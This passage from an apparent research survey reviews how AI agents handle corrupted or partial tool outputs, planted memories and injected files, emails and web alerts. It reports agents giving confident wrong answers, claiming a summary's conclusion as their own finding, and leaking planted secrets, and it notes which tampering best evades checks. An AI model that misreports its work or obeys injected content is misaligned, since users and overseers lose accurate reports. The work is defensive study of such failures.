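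Partial tampering reduces sensitivity (d′). Suppose tampered reports score 0.5 on average instead of 2. With the criterion at 1.0, the reader still flags 16% of correct reports but catches only 31% of the tampered ones. For a reader who has only the report, version (c) has a d′ of zero, so any criterion that catches half of those reports also flags half of the correct ones. A stated row count would help because it raises d′, whereas a warning to be careful only lowers the criterion.

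This distinction fits what happened when Yang and colleagues told models to compare search results with their own knowledge. If we count answers that avoided a false value as catches and wrong answers on correct results as false alarms, the catch rate rose from 24.6% to 32.4% and the false-alarm rate from 5.8% to 9.1%. That gives a d′ of about 0.88 both with and without the instruction. By this measure, the instruction made the models more suspicious but no better at telling good results from bad ones. The calculation is rough because it uses averages across models and some of the wrong answers may have had other causes.

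### Judging the source and judging the content

We have so far treated a reader's suspicion as a single score, but Sperber and colleagues (2010) divided it in two. They introduced the term "epistemic vigilance" for the mental abilities people use to avoid being misled by others. People judge whether a speaker is competent and honest (vigilance towards the source) and whether a claim fits with what they already believe (vigilance towards the content). The two affect each other, so a trusted friend can persuade us of something surprising, and an absurd claim can make us doubt the friend.

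Speakers sometimes gain by deceiving, so Sperber and colleagues argue that if listeners believed everything, they would often lose by listening, and communication would not have lasted. Some psychologists, notably Daniel Gilbert, have argued that people first believe whatever they understand and reject it only with further effort. Sperber and colleagues reply that understanding a claim requires only provisional trust, with vigilance running in the background. They compare this to walking down a busy street, where we trust other people not to bump into us but still notice someone careless.

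Partial tampering can pass both tests. The revenue report in version (c) comes from the company's own files, and its total looks ordinary. Judging the source is especially weak here because readers normally trust or distrust a document as a whole, so they trust an altered row along with the rest. This is an inference from the theory, which Sperber and colleagues did not test.

Both kinds of judgement appear in a study of people using chatbots. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers spend half an hour each on a task from their own work, thinking aloud as they went. They didn't tell the researchers beforehand that they were interested in verification. They identified seven factors that influenced whether the researchers checked an answer:

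- the type of task
- how important checking seemed
- the effort of checking compared with its benefit
- how accurate the answer seemed
- trust in the chatbot
- whether the answer seemed relevant
- whether the conversation seemed consistent

The researchers often checked content that conflicted with what they knew. A summary that merged two items from a list in the original paper also prompted a check. Knowledge could also reassure them, for example when an answer mentioned a familiar author. People new to a topic had the most to gain from checking, but they often did not check at all because they lacked the knowledge to notice an error.

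Participants' trust in the source rose and fell during a session. One participant checked a quotation, found it in the paper and then accepted the next two without checking. Properly formatted academic references reassured one participant but made another suspicious, because the chatbot had invented references before. Answers that opened by rephrasing the question seemed relevant even when the rest of the answer did not address it.

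Six of the 16 participants noticed inaccuracies and accepted them. One saw that a summary named GPT-4 when the paper had used GPT-4V, and decided that it hardly mattered. This may have been sensible, since the error had little effect on the task. Six participants also put off checking until they needed the information for their own writing, which, according to the study, may never happen. Thinking aloud reveals only conscious decisions, so the study is better evidence of what makes people check than of what they miss.

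### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Researchers have tried some of these tests on language models. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) includes questions such as how many dwarves befriended Cinderella. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* used 54 sentences that contained the right word, a close substitute or a distant one. ChatGPT tended to overlook close substitutes, as people do, while Vicuna, an open model, did not show this pattern. Both are early models, so the result is mostly of historical interest.

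*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls a model's error a semantic illusion if the model can answer the same question, or an equivalent one, correctly without further training. It notes that few researchers have explored the idea in language models. *When Context Misleads* (2026) ran a related test using Dutch texts from three experiments on human readers. A word such as "again" prompts the reader to look for an earlier event, and a similar but wrong event can make an incoherent text seem coherent. The paper found evidence of this illusion in ten models. However, none of these reading tests gave a model a tool to check what it had read.

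Choice blindness looks quite different in models than in people. Wu asked 15 models to choose between two responses and then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%. But the models could find the mismatch by rereading their earlier answer in the context, whereas people had to remember theirs. Wu then had the models make the first choice without giving reasons. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the 15 models, in one case from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still rejected the false claim almost every time, so a model doesn't necessarily need its written reasons to detect the change.

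Researchers have also tried to build monitoring into models. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) translated Nelson and Narens's theory and an older one by the psychologist John Flavell into algorithms, but did not test them. *Before you ‹think›, monitor* (Oh, 2025) then built a system from Flavell's theory. The model rates how hard a problem is, picks a strategy, solves the problem and scores its own solution. If the score is too low, it starts again.

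On 659 school arithmetic problems, a small Llama model solved 75.4% with this system, compared with 68.4% and 67.1% for two methods that only review answers after writing them. It took 28% to 38% longer. Oh ran the test once, with one model, and acknowledges the difficulty ratings may not reflect what happens inside the model. The system checks only the model's own work, so it could not detect the missing rows in version (c).

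### Taking a summary for one's own work

*Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) describes a case that resembles choice blindness more closely. When an agent's context fills up, the surrounding software replaces the history with something shorter, often a summary that the same model writes, in a process called compaction. The agent was fixing a problem with text copied from a terminal program. It had worked out that an add-on could intercept the program's copy function and had decided to build one. After compaction, it told the user that this was impossible.

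Woolford and Suzuki saved the session just before compaction and reran it from that point using the open model Qwen3.8-27B. Without compaction, the agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs. With an ordinary summary, it did so in 13 of 35. With their own method, which preserves the agent's visible messages word for word and tells the agent what is missing, it did so in 24 of 35.

In 26 of the 35 ordinary summaries, the model stated flatly that nothing could intercept the copy function, although the agent had concluded the opposite. The agents mostly knew they were working from a summary. In 12 runs, they doubted one of its claims and checked it, but the claim was almost always about stray spaces, which a quick test could resolve. They treated the verdict on the copy function as settled, and sometimes as their own finding. One agent wrote "I confirmed earlier" about a claim that came only from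 the summary. Woolford and Suzuki call this a confusion of source and compare it to people defending a choice they never made.

This account comes from an exploratory reading of one session's reruns. Whether a Qwen agent kept to its plan also had no clear link to what the summary claimed, and several agents overturned a strongly negative summary. Another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, abandoned the plan in all 20 runs with an ordinary summary, and 16 of those summaries concluded that there was no supported way to carry it out. But Terra's reasoning is hidden, so nobody can tell whether it mistook the summary's conclusion for its own.

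Separate evidence shows that the label matters. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that a model tended to stick to an earlier answer when it could see that answer and believed it to be its own. When the researchers attributed the answer to another model, the effect disappeared, and the model changed its mind in 33.2% of cases with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden. Chen and colleagues likewise found that models reject a false statement more readily when it comes from outside. A model may therefore be less likely to check a false claim that has made it into its own summary than the same claim on a web page. Applying this to attacks is an inference, because nobody planted the false claims in Woolford and Suzuki's sessions.

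Telling an agent which statements need checking may help. Woolford and Suzuki's method includes a tool for searching the full history and a message that asks the agent to separate earlier claims from evidence. Agents made 37 searches with the message and 37 without it. Eight of the searches made with the message asked about earlier designs or decisions, compared with none of those made without it. Agents kept to the plan in 24 of 35 runs with the message and 20 of 35 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

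## Which cues make an AI agent look again?

A message can prompt an agent to look something up, as in Woolford and Suzuki's reruns. An agent can also react to something in the input itself, such as an impossible value or an unfamiliar file.

Most studies of these cues compare final answers to see whether suspicious-looking material misleads an agent less often than ordinary-looking material. A few record whether the agent does extra work, such as opening a record or running a second search. The two measures can give different results. For example, a model that reads that Germany's chancellor is "11" can answer from memory without checking anything. An agent that does repeat its search may get the same false answer and pass it on.

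### Corrupting three tools

Yang and colleagues at Seoul National University made the widest set of comparisons. They gave 14 models three kinds of task, each with its own tool, and corrupted only the part of each tool output that was relevant to the answer.

The web search test used 418 factual questions. Agents wrote their own queries and got up to five results per query. Before an agent saw the results, another model rewrote them so that a false answer fitted naturally into the text. For a question about the German chancellor, the confusable answer was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. The unrelated answer was "11", which was correct for a different question. The fictitious answer was Teslan Fengrave, an invented name. Where the true answer was a number or a date, the fictitious one was an absurd value, such as the year 54543 instead of 1971.

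For summaries, agents could ask a sub-agent, a second language model, to read any of 45 documents and report back in five sentences. Yang and colleagues either replaced a main claim in the report with a false one or added a false claim to a correct report. In one report on *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the Transformer, the false claim was that the model uses convolution instead of attention.

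Agents ran code to solve 300 arithmetic problems, and the software multiplied or divided every number in the output by a fixed factor. The factor was at most 2 in one condition and between about 2 and 101 in the other. In half the problems, the software also reversed the sign.

### How wrong the value looks

Averaged across the 14 models, the results were:

| Tool | False content | Adoption rate | Override rate |
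|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Confusable answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Web search | Fictitious answer | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Web search | Unrelated answer | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Sub-agent | Claim replaced | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | Claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code runner | Wrong by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Code runner | Wrong by a factor of 2 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

When searching, agents adopted fictitious answers almost three times as often as unrelated ones. All 14 models favored the fictitious answers. This is odd, because an invented person seems a stranger mistake than the answer to another question.

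One likely reason is that an unrelated answer is often the wrong kind of thing. Recognizing that "11" can't be a chancellor takes no knowledge of politics. But a chancellor could be someone the model has never heard of, especially if the office changed hands after its training. The invented names followed real naming conventions, so their form gave no reason to reject them. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, agents should reject absurd numbers more often than invented names, but the fictitious condition mixes the two.

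Agents were far less likely to adopt an arithmetic result when its sign was wrong than when only its size was wrong. When a result was off by a factor of up to 2, agents adopted it in 56.3% of runs if the sign was right and 14.7% if it was wrong. Increasing the factor to as much as 101 had a much smaller effect.

A wrong sign can be easy to spot without doing the calculation. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, adopted every corrupted logarithm, including those with a reversed sign, but only half of the corrupted powers. Unlike a logarithm, a positive number raised to a power can't be negative. The model may have rejected every negative power and accepted the rest, but the figures for each operation combine both signs, so they can't confirm this.

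Agents also did better when they could easily do the calculation themselves. When a false result had the right sign, they adopted it in 20.5% of additions and 64.4% of multiplications. Agents get neither kind of help with the total in version (c) of the revenue report.

Models can also accept impossible evidence. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, includes a case in which the locations involved made the evidence physically impossible, yet none of eleven models objected. Some called a verification tool, treated its approval as conclusive and reported full confidence, although the tool had checked only timestamps and not whether the locations were possible. Others explained the problem away with remarks such as "likely in transit".

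### What the model already knows

Agents resisted false material better when they were more likely to know the truth. Yang and colleagues found that agents adopted a sub-agent's false replacement claim in 24.0% of cases when the claim was about a paper published before the models' training data ended. The figure was 55.4% for newer papers and 40.8% for nineteenth-century novels. In web search, agents adopted answers easily confused with the correct one in 59.7% of runs for facts that never change and 76.6% for facts that change quickly.

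Even when a model had answered a question correctly without searching, confusable search answers still displaced the correct one about 54% of the time for unchanging facts and 56% for fast-changing ones. Reasoning before answering helped somewhat. In the larger of two Qwen models, the reasoning version adopted 57.7% of confusable search answers, compared with 75.7% for the non-reasoning version. For the smaller model, the figures were 63.1% and 81.9%.

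Agents adopted false claims most often when they had no other source of information. In one extension of the study, agents answered four-choice questions about long texts that they could consult only through a sub-agent's report. In 94.7% of runs, they chose the answer supported by a false sentence in the report. The override rate was 91.9%, but this probably overstates how much knowledge the models gave up, because their accuracy without the report averaged only 40.3% and some of their original correct answers must have been lucky guesses.

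Accuracy fell even further when two tools were wrong at once. Six models had to look up a fact and then calculate with it. Their accuracy was over 98% when the tools returned correct results and between 20% and 26% when both returned false ones.

Yang and colleagues also tested four stronger models on 90 of the search questions. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted confusable answers in 49% to 59% of runs and had override rates of 33% to 40%. They were less easily misled than the average of the original 14 models. These estimates are rough because each model answered each question only once. Sonnet 5's override rate, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 55%.

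### Who supplied the information

Six of the models also received the same false content outside a tool return, either as something the user had found or under a heading that marked it as context. For arithmetic, agents adopted a false result in 40.2% of runs when it came from the code runner, but only 1.8% when the user supplied it and 3.8% when it appeared as context.

The comparison may show when a model does its own work, which is a simpler explanation than distrust of the user. Agents with the code runner were told to use it to solve the problem. A model that only finds a number beside the question can do the calculation itself, and most of these models get such problems right without a tool.

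The other tasks support this reading, because the source made little difference in them. Agents adopted false search content in 75.4% of runs when it came from a tool, 77.4% when it came from the user and 82.7% when it appeared as context. For the sub-agent's reports, all three rates were between 36% and 39%.

Labels on search results also had little effect. Yang and colleagues attached a reliability label to each result and told agents to consider it. Agents adopted false answers in 70.3% of runs when the label was "low" and 74.9% when it was "high", compared with 75.4% without a label. When the label gave a reliability of 0.10, the rate was 71.5%. Labels that named the source as Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X lowered the rate by three to four percentage points. Without the instruction to consider the labels, none had a clear effect. But every result in a search carried the same label,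 so agents could not switch to one labelled as more reliable. Labels might matter more when they differ between results.

### How a tool describes its own results

A tool's output can also indicate that its results are incomplete. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied a research assistant that searches the 17,807 historical documents of the Pilsudski Institute in New York. Its date search returned at most 20 documents, introduced with "Found 20 document(s)", even for 1920, for which the archive held 4,772. As in version (c) of the revenue report, every document listed was genuine and nothing indicated that others were missing. The cause was ordinary software design, not an attacker.

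Jeffries uses "formatter" for the code that turns a tool's result into text for the model, and calls a formatter "warped" when that text misrepresents what the tool did. He tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro with warped and repaired wording of the same results. For instance, the repaired text for the date search included the fact that it was showing the first 20 of 4,772 documents. The table shows the share of answers containing a claim the evidence did not support.

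| What the warped wording left out | Warped | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| The tool had searched only part of the text | 100% | 8% |
| More documents matched than the tool returned | 62% | 0% |
| A page number was only an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Which numbering system an identifier belonged to | 100% | 94% |

Better wording did not fix the last fault. Users asked for the number of a page scan, but the tool had returned only a document number. Agents gave the document number as if it were the scan number, even when a tag marked it as a document. Only 7 of 120 answers with the repaired wording said that the output contained no scan number. In the real archive, almost every document number is also a valid scan number for something else, so a later lookup would return the wrong page without an error.

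To test whether a second model would catch the errors, Jeffries then wrote false answers and asked three models whether the tool's output supported them. For the first three faults, the models accepted the answers in all 90 trials with the warped wording and rejected them in all 90 with the repaired wording.

In a separate test, models received the missing facts and judged 46 false answers that agents had actually written. They still accepted the answers 61% of the time when asked whether the answers were supported, but never when asked whether the answers were correct. A second reader who sees only the same incomplete text therefore offers little protection.

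These effects on the agents' answers are large, but the test could not show whether agents would check further, because each agent received one tool return and had to answer at once. The repaired wording also added both facts and instructions, such as not to tell the user that a term was absent, and Jeffries did not test the facts alone. He also chose cases that would expose the faults, so the percentages don't indicate how common such errors are in practice.

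### Signs of suspicion during a run

Yang and colleagues compared how many tool calls agents made when tools returned correct results and when they returned false ones. Agents often made more calls when the results were false, and nearly every model did so with the code runner. This is their best evidence that a suspicious result can prompt a check, although an agent might also search again just to find a clearer answer.

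The extra calls had little chance of helping. The code runner applied the same factor every time an agent worked on a problem, so recalculating, even by a different method, gave a result that was wrong in the same way and would have seemed to confirm the false answer. An agent could have exposed the fault by asking the code runner to print the number 1. The software also rewrote the results of follow-up searches.

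Some agents mentioned conflicts in their reasoning even when they adopted a confusable answer. In search runs where this happened, two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 49.9% and 59.3% of their final reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mentioned one in 27 of the 43 available reasoning summaries, but none of those 43 answers warned the user. Two GPT models mentioned conflicts in only 4% to 15% of cases across search and arithmetic. But OpenAI releases only summaries of its models' reasoning, so the full reasoning may have mentioned conflicts that the summaries left out. The count also includes remarks about things like rounding, which don't necessarily mean that the model doubted the answer.

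The internal activity of three models gave a stronger signal. Yang and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on each model's activity just after it received its first result from the code runner. They used only runs in which the model went on to accept that result. Given one correct and one corrupted result, the probes rated the corrupted one as more likely to be false at least 99.3% of the time.

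Information that separates good returns from bad ones was therefore present in models that showed no sign of using it. But the probes may have detected surface features of the altered numbers, such as unexpected minus signs, which a model can represent without treating them as a warning.

Yang and colleagues next tried to make the models act on this information. They added the average difference between the two kinds of activity to the model's activity as it wrote, a method called steering. Steering didn't reliably help the models find the right answer, even when it made them adopt fewer false results. At low strength, it cut one Qwen model's adoption of false results from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy on the problems with false results from 23% to 29%. At four times that strength, the model solved only 10% of problems even when the results it received were correct. For Gemma-4-31B,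 the low strength reduced adoption only from 28% to 25%, and accuracy on the problems with false results fell from 17% to 7%.

### Asking for a check

An instruction can prompt a check even if the agent isn't suspicious, but the one Yang and colleagues used still relied on a cue, which was a conflict between a return and what the agent knew. In that case, agents were told to run one clearly different search or calculation to look for evidence against the return. Adoption fell from 75.4% to 70.0% in search, from 39.0% to 35.2% for sub-agent reports and from 40.2% to 30.4% in arithmetic. Accuracy with correct returns hardly changed, unlike with the earlier instruction to compare search results with existing knowledge.

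The averages combine models that responded very differently. GPT-5.4 nano's adoption rate in arithmetic fell from 60.4% to 31.3%, but its rate in search did not improve. The instruction may work better outside the experiment, where a second source could be correct. But it would not help an agent that saw no conflict, as with the revenue report.

A third instruction told agents to report conflicting evidence in their answers. It lowered adoption of false content in search to 72.0% but made little difference in the other tasks. Without instructions, few models warned users. One that did, Muse-Glimmer-30B, gave a warning in 53.3% of the search runs where it adopted false content. Excluding this model lowers the overall warning rate from 4.2% to 1.5%.

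Training also produced mixed results. Training models on examples of successful resistance to false returns made two of three models adopt false returns more often, in one case raising the rate from 68.8% to 78.6%. Training them to prefer a resistant answer over a misled one lowered the rate in all three, but by less than five points. Rewarding correct answers lowered it in only one. In a fourth model, learning from a teacher model's answers left the rate slightly higher and cut accuracy with correct search results from 93.1% to 73.0% or less. These training runs were fairly small, so a developer's full training process might still produce better results.

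### Familiar files and direct commands

The experiments so far used preset errors, but Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested deliberate deception in *ClawSafety*. They built 120 scenarios in which a personal agent works through a realistic set of files, emails and web pages, one of which contains harmful material. They refined this material against leading models beforehand but did not adapt it during a run.

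A case study by Wei and colleagues comes close to showing that an agent is more likely to check a file when it is new. When an attacker had replaced a script that was already in the workspace, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran it without reading it again. When a similar script arrived as a new file, the agent read it, traced what it would do and refused to run it. Wei and colleagues conclude that agents trust files that have an established history. This is plausible, and it would help an attacker who can alter an existing file, but they don't say how many trials the comparison rests on.

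In eight scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 disclosed all 40 planted secrets when the workspace identified colleagues by name, but 19 when it used job titles instead. With names, the agent may have been matching the sender of a harmful email to a colleague it already knew. The result shows that the agent behaved more safely with job titles, but not that it made an extra check.

Attacks also succeeded more often through the agent's own instruction files (69.4%) than through email (60.5%) or web pages (38.4%), averaged over seven combinations of model and agent software. But in one of the three software packages, Sonnet 4.6 was more vulnerable to email than to instruction files.

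A comparison of three web pages suggests that commands attract more scrutiny than statements. The pages looked alike, and each contained a false security alert. Two alerts told the agent, Sonnet 4.6, to change a record. It rejected both, in one case after comparing the claim with four other sources. The third alert only reported that two values did not match, and the agent copied this false finding into a report for an executive without checking it. Schlichtkrull's distinction between hidden instructions and attacks by content would lead us to expect this. But three pages and one model are very little evidence, and the alerts differed in content as well as wording.

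### Choosing which memory to check

A more direct way to study checks is to give an agent a limited number and see how it uses them. In the main experiment of *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026), an agent inherited six one-line memories about running a business and could open the original records behind two of them before making a decision. One memory was about a targeted discount. In one version, it included the loss of customers the discount had caused and the company's ban on reusing it. In the other, neutral remarks replaced both details.

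Agents opened the record behind this memory in 66.9% of runs with the neutral version but only 20.1% with the ban. If they had picked two memories at random, they would have opened it in 33% of runs, so they checked it less often than chance when it read like a settled rule.

This mattered in some runs where the rule was out of date because a later record had lifted the ban. The agent could learn this only by opening the record. After the ban was lifted, a competitor's price cut made the discount attractive, but agents still followed the outdated ban in 116 of 150 runs. In the 32 runs where they had opened the record, they always made the decision it supported. When the software replaced one of the agent's two choices with that record, 145 of 150 decisions matched it. Ten more models, nine of them from developers new to the study, showed the same pattern.

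The agents opened the record in 5.3% of runs when they could check one memory, 17.0% with two, 41.7% with three and 88.7% with four. They weren't avoiding it altogether, but they seem to have ranked it below most of the other memories.

Nakayashiki also tried to change which memories agents checked. Adding the date of the latest record to every memory had no clear effect. A sentence telling agents to prefer memories that state a limit on one of the options worked much better, even though it didn't say which memory was out of date. With three such memories in the store and one check allowed, agents chose the crucial one in 43.7% of runs, up from 0.3%. With two checks, decisions that matched the current record rose from 16 out of 150 to all 150. A rule to prefer the oldest memories changed nothing, so the content of the advice mattered.

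This rule worked in a scenario where the outdated ban applied to the most tempting option. It might direct the agent to the wrong record if the false memory described an opportunity instead of a limit. An attacker could choose which kind of false memory to plant, although the experiment involved no attacker.

In the follow-up *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (2026), Nakayashiki allowed agents only one check. Changing the single character that indicated which of two plans was active shifted the choice of what to check by 78 percentage points, and by 82 in a rerun. Together with Nakayashiki's earlier work, this suggests that agents mostly check the memories behind the plan they already have in mind.

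The follow-up also tested a note recommending which memory to verify first. One version identified the memory by number, and the other described it as a record that could rule out the plan the agent was not pursuing. Across six models, agents checked the right memory 35 points more often with the description than with the number. Across nine other models, the difference was only 7 points, too small to meet the study's standard.

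Recent models differed widely in how they reacted to the note. Claude Opus 5 checked the recommended memory in all 40 runs when the note gave only the description, and in none when it gave only the number. When the note gave both, Opus 5 ignored the recommendation in all 40 runs. In a wider test with 72 generated scenarios, adding the number to the description made Opus 5 follow the recommendation 41 percentage points less often and Claude Fable 5.1 follow it 82 points less often. For GPT-6 Astra, the change was less than nine points.

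Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 may treat a pointer to one specific record as a suspicious command, much as Sonnet 4.6 treated alerts with instructions to change something. Nakayashiki makes no claim about the cause, but the same hint can lead one new model to make the intended check and keep another from making it.

### Ranking the cues

The table ranks the cues by how strong the evidence is that they matter at all, not by how large their effect is. The cues with the strongest evidence come first.

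| Cue | Does it change answers? | Does it start a check? |
|---|---|---|
| A value that breaks a rule or conflicts with knowledge | Yes, in 14 models | Probably, since tool calls increase |
| The agent's current plan, or advice on what to check | Yes, for the advice | Yes, but only when a check is on offer |
| A statement that the return is incomplete | Yes, in three models | Not tested |
| An instruction to verify conflicting returns | Somewhat, in six models | Not measured separately |
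| A low reliability label | Slightly, in six models | Not measured |
| An unfamiliar file or a direct command | Yes, in a few cases | Yes, in a few cases |

Values that look wrong come first because Yang and colleagues varied them systematically across many models, and all 14 models adopted unrelated search answers less often than confusable ones. The memory experiments are the best direct evidence about checks, but they show which record an agent opens when offered a choice and are much weaker evidence of whether it would look unprompted. Stating that information was incomplete also had large effects, but this was tested in only one archive system, where agents had no opportunity to check.

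Unfamiliar files and commands rank last, even though agents most clearly stopped to investigate in those cases. A repeated experiment could easily move them up the table. For instance, it could give agents the same altered file under an old name and a new one and count how often they open it before using it. The ranking is also least certain for the newest models. None of the experiments that varied how wrong a value looked included Opus 5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, and there was no common response among these models in the memory experiments that did include them.

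## Does partial tampering that looks normal escape the check?

Agents reject a value most readily when it breaks a rule or contradicts something they know. Partial tampering can avoid both, as version (c) of the revenue report shows. In the experiments closest to this case, agents gave confident wrong answers much more often when tools returned incomplete or slightly wrong data that looked normal than when the tools failed openly.

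### Nine ways for a tool to fail

Kaynar and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University made the most direct comparison, using a testbed called RetryRealistic. It gives an agent eight tools, including a file reader, a database, a local web server, a calculator and a restricted command line. The files and databases are real, so when the agent is refused access to a file, the error comes from the operating system itself. Each of the 30 tasks has a known correct answer and a planned way around the fault.

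In each run, the software makes one tool call fail in one of nine ways. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases clear up half the time on a second try. The other six faults persist, so an agent that repeats the call is refused or gets damaged data again.

Four agents (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5) completed 2,100 runs with a fault. Another model compared each final answer with the correct one and classed the run as correct, a confident wrong answer, or an honest failure, in which the agent reported that it couldn't get the data or gave no result.

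| Fault | Confident wrong answer | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated but plausible data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission refused | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Script ends with an error | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
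| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Agents almost never got around a permission refusal, but they usually admitted that they hadn't. With truncated data, they gave a confident wrong answer 38.3% of the time, two and a half times as often as after a refusal. That figure is probably too low, because in 84 of the 307 runs where this fault fired, the tool returned something the software couldn't degrade, such as a single row. Besides cutting rows, the fault rescaled the numbers in web responses.

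The agents also differed in how often they gave confident wrong answers. DeepSeek-V4 did so in 5.5% of all faulted runs and Llama-3.1-8B in 25.9%. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the correct answer almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but gave confident wrong answers more than three times as often. Even DeepSeek-V4 gave confident wrong answers in 27.2% of runs with truncated data.

### Changing only what the tool returns

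The nine faults affect different tools and tasks, which could explain some of these differences. Kaynar and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on 27 tasks. They kept the tool, the moment of failure and the persistence of the fault the same, and changed only what the tool returned.

| Tool return | Confident wrong answer | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 35.2% | 22.8% | 42.0% |
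| Valid but empty result | 19.8% | 24.7% | 55.6% |
| Refusal | 16.0% | 23.5% | 60.5% |

The content of the return therefore matters in itself. Every agent gave confident wrong answers more often with partial data than with a refusal, though the gap was much larger for DeepSeek-V4 (25% with partial data, 0% with a refusal) than for Llama-3.1-8B (37% and 33%).

The share of honest failures hardly changed. Agents gave more correct answers after a refusal than after receiving partial data, probably because a refusal made them look for the data elsewhere, while partial data led them to stop searching. The experiment involved no attacker, but the result suggests that an attacker who wants the company to believe a wrong total would do better to delete nine rows than the whole report.

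### Did the agents try again?

Kaynar and colleagues attribute the wrong answers to silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts faulty data the first time it sees them. Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times gave confident wrong answers in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried at most once. This is evidence against the rival explanation that agents retry until they run short of steps and then make something up.

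That comparison is weaker than it looks. A truncated read never visibly fails, so every run with truncated data falls into the low-retry group and raises its rate. Among permission refusals and login errors alone, the rate stayed between 11% and 15% no matter how often the agent retried.

A second count measures how often the agent repeated the faulted call itself. The truncation and malformed-output faults fired in 609 runs, including the 84 in which truncation changed nothing. The agent repeated the call at most once in 554 of the 609 runs (91%), and 27.8% of those 554 ended in a confident wrong answer.

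This is good evidence that agents seldom repeat a call, but it doesn't show how often they check their inputs. "At most once" includes agents that repeated the call once, which may well have been an input check. An agent could also have checked another way, such as counting a file's lines with a different tool. Because the fault persisted, that would have been a better check than repeating the call. Only 55 runs included more than one repeat, too few to show whether repeating helped.

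### Reasoning, instructions and a monitor

When Kaynar and colleagues stopped the agents from writing out their reasoning, the share of correct answers stayed the same, but confident wrong answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of runs. When the data was truncated, they rose from 38% to 52%. Writing out their reasoning seems to give agents some chance to notice that a result looks incomplete.

However, more reasoning isn't always better. Kraishan compared three reasoning models, which are built to reason at length, with ordinary versions from the same families. The reasoning models were 9.3 percentage points less likely to treat a faulty result as a problem, though this measure counts only visible reactions.

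An instruction to be honest helped only when the failure was already visible to the agent. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value. Confident wrong answers fell from 15% to 6% after a permission refusal but went from 38% to 40% with truncated data. An agent can add up half the rows without inventing a value or detecting that the rest are missing.

Kraishan tried a more direct instruction on two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, telling them to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. The models reacted to plausible wrong values in 60.6% of runs without the instruction and 59.6% with it. Both rates overstate how well the agents detected wrong values, because across the six models Kraishan tested, agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the call had succeeded.

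Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor, a stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) that reads the agent's log. After an error appears, the monitor reviews each step and can send the agent advice. When the agent submits an answer, ordinary code checks whether its main values appear in the tool returns. For sums, averages and counts, the code also recalculates the result from the rows the agent retrieved. A final model call checks whether the answer addresses the original question. If the answer fails a check, the agent can revise it once.

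An earlier version only prompted a model to judge whether the answer was fabricated. The model flagged 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones, so its flags were little better than chance. The final version raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut the share of confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8%.

The monitor helped least with truncated data, where confident wrong answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of the 324 runs with this fault, it never acted, because it acts only after an error and truncated data produces none. The recalculation didn't help either, because the code adds up the same incomplete rows as the agent. With the checks in code but without the last model call, the rate of confident wrong answers was 40.7%, no better than without a monitor.

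### Stronger models and ordinary services

The faults in RetryRealistic are not attacks, and its four agents are well below the strongest models of late 2026.

Newer models do no better when a wrong result gives no sign of being wrong. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) asked agents how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. The faulty service might ignore one condition and return a plausible count, and it returned the same wrong count every time. Seven open models reported a wrong number in 74.0% of these runs, and three OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna) did so in 70.2%.

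The agents could have exposed the fault with further queries, for example by counting the records that meet a condition and those that don't, then checking that the two counts add up to the total. But the original count itself gave them no reason to try.

Services often return incomplete results even when there is no attacker. Dip and colleagues found at least one silent failure in 11 of 15 public research services. When they asked for more records per page than a service allowed, 6 of the 14 services they could test returned fewer records without reporting an error. Zhang (2026) estimated in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* that about a fifth of web pages returned with a success code lack their main content. An incomplete result is therefore weak evidence of tampering, and an agent that treated each one as an attack would raise many false alarms.

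### Why missing material is hard to see

A model can have trouble spotting a deletion even when it has the original to compare against. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of the lines or numbers removed, and asked them to list what was missing. The texts were poems, number sequences and proposed changes to computer code. The original and copy together averaged about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

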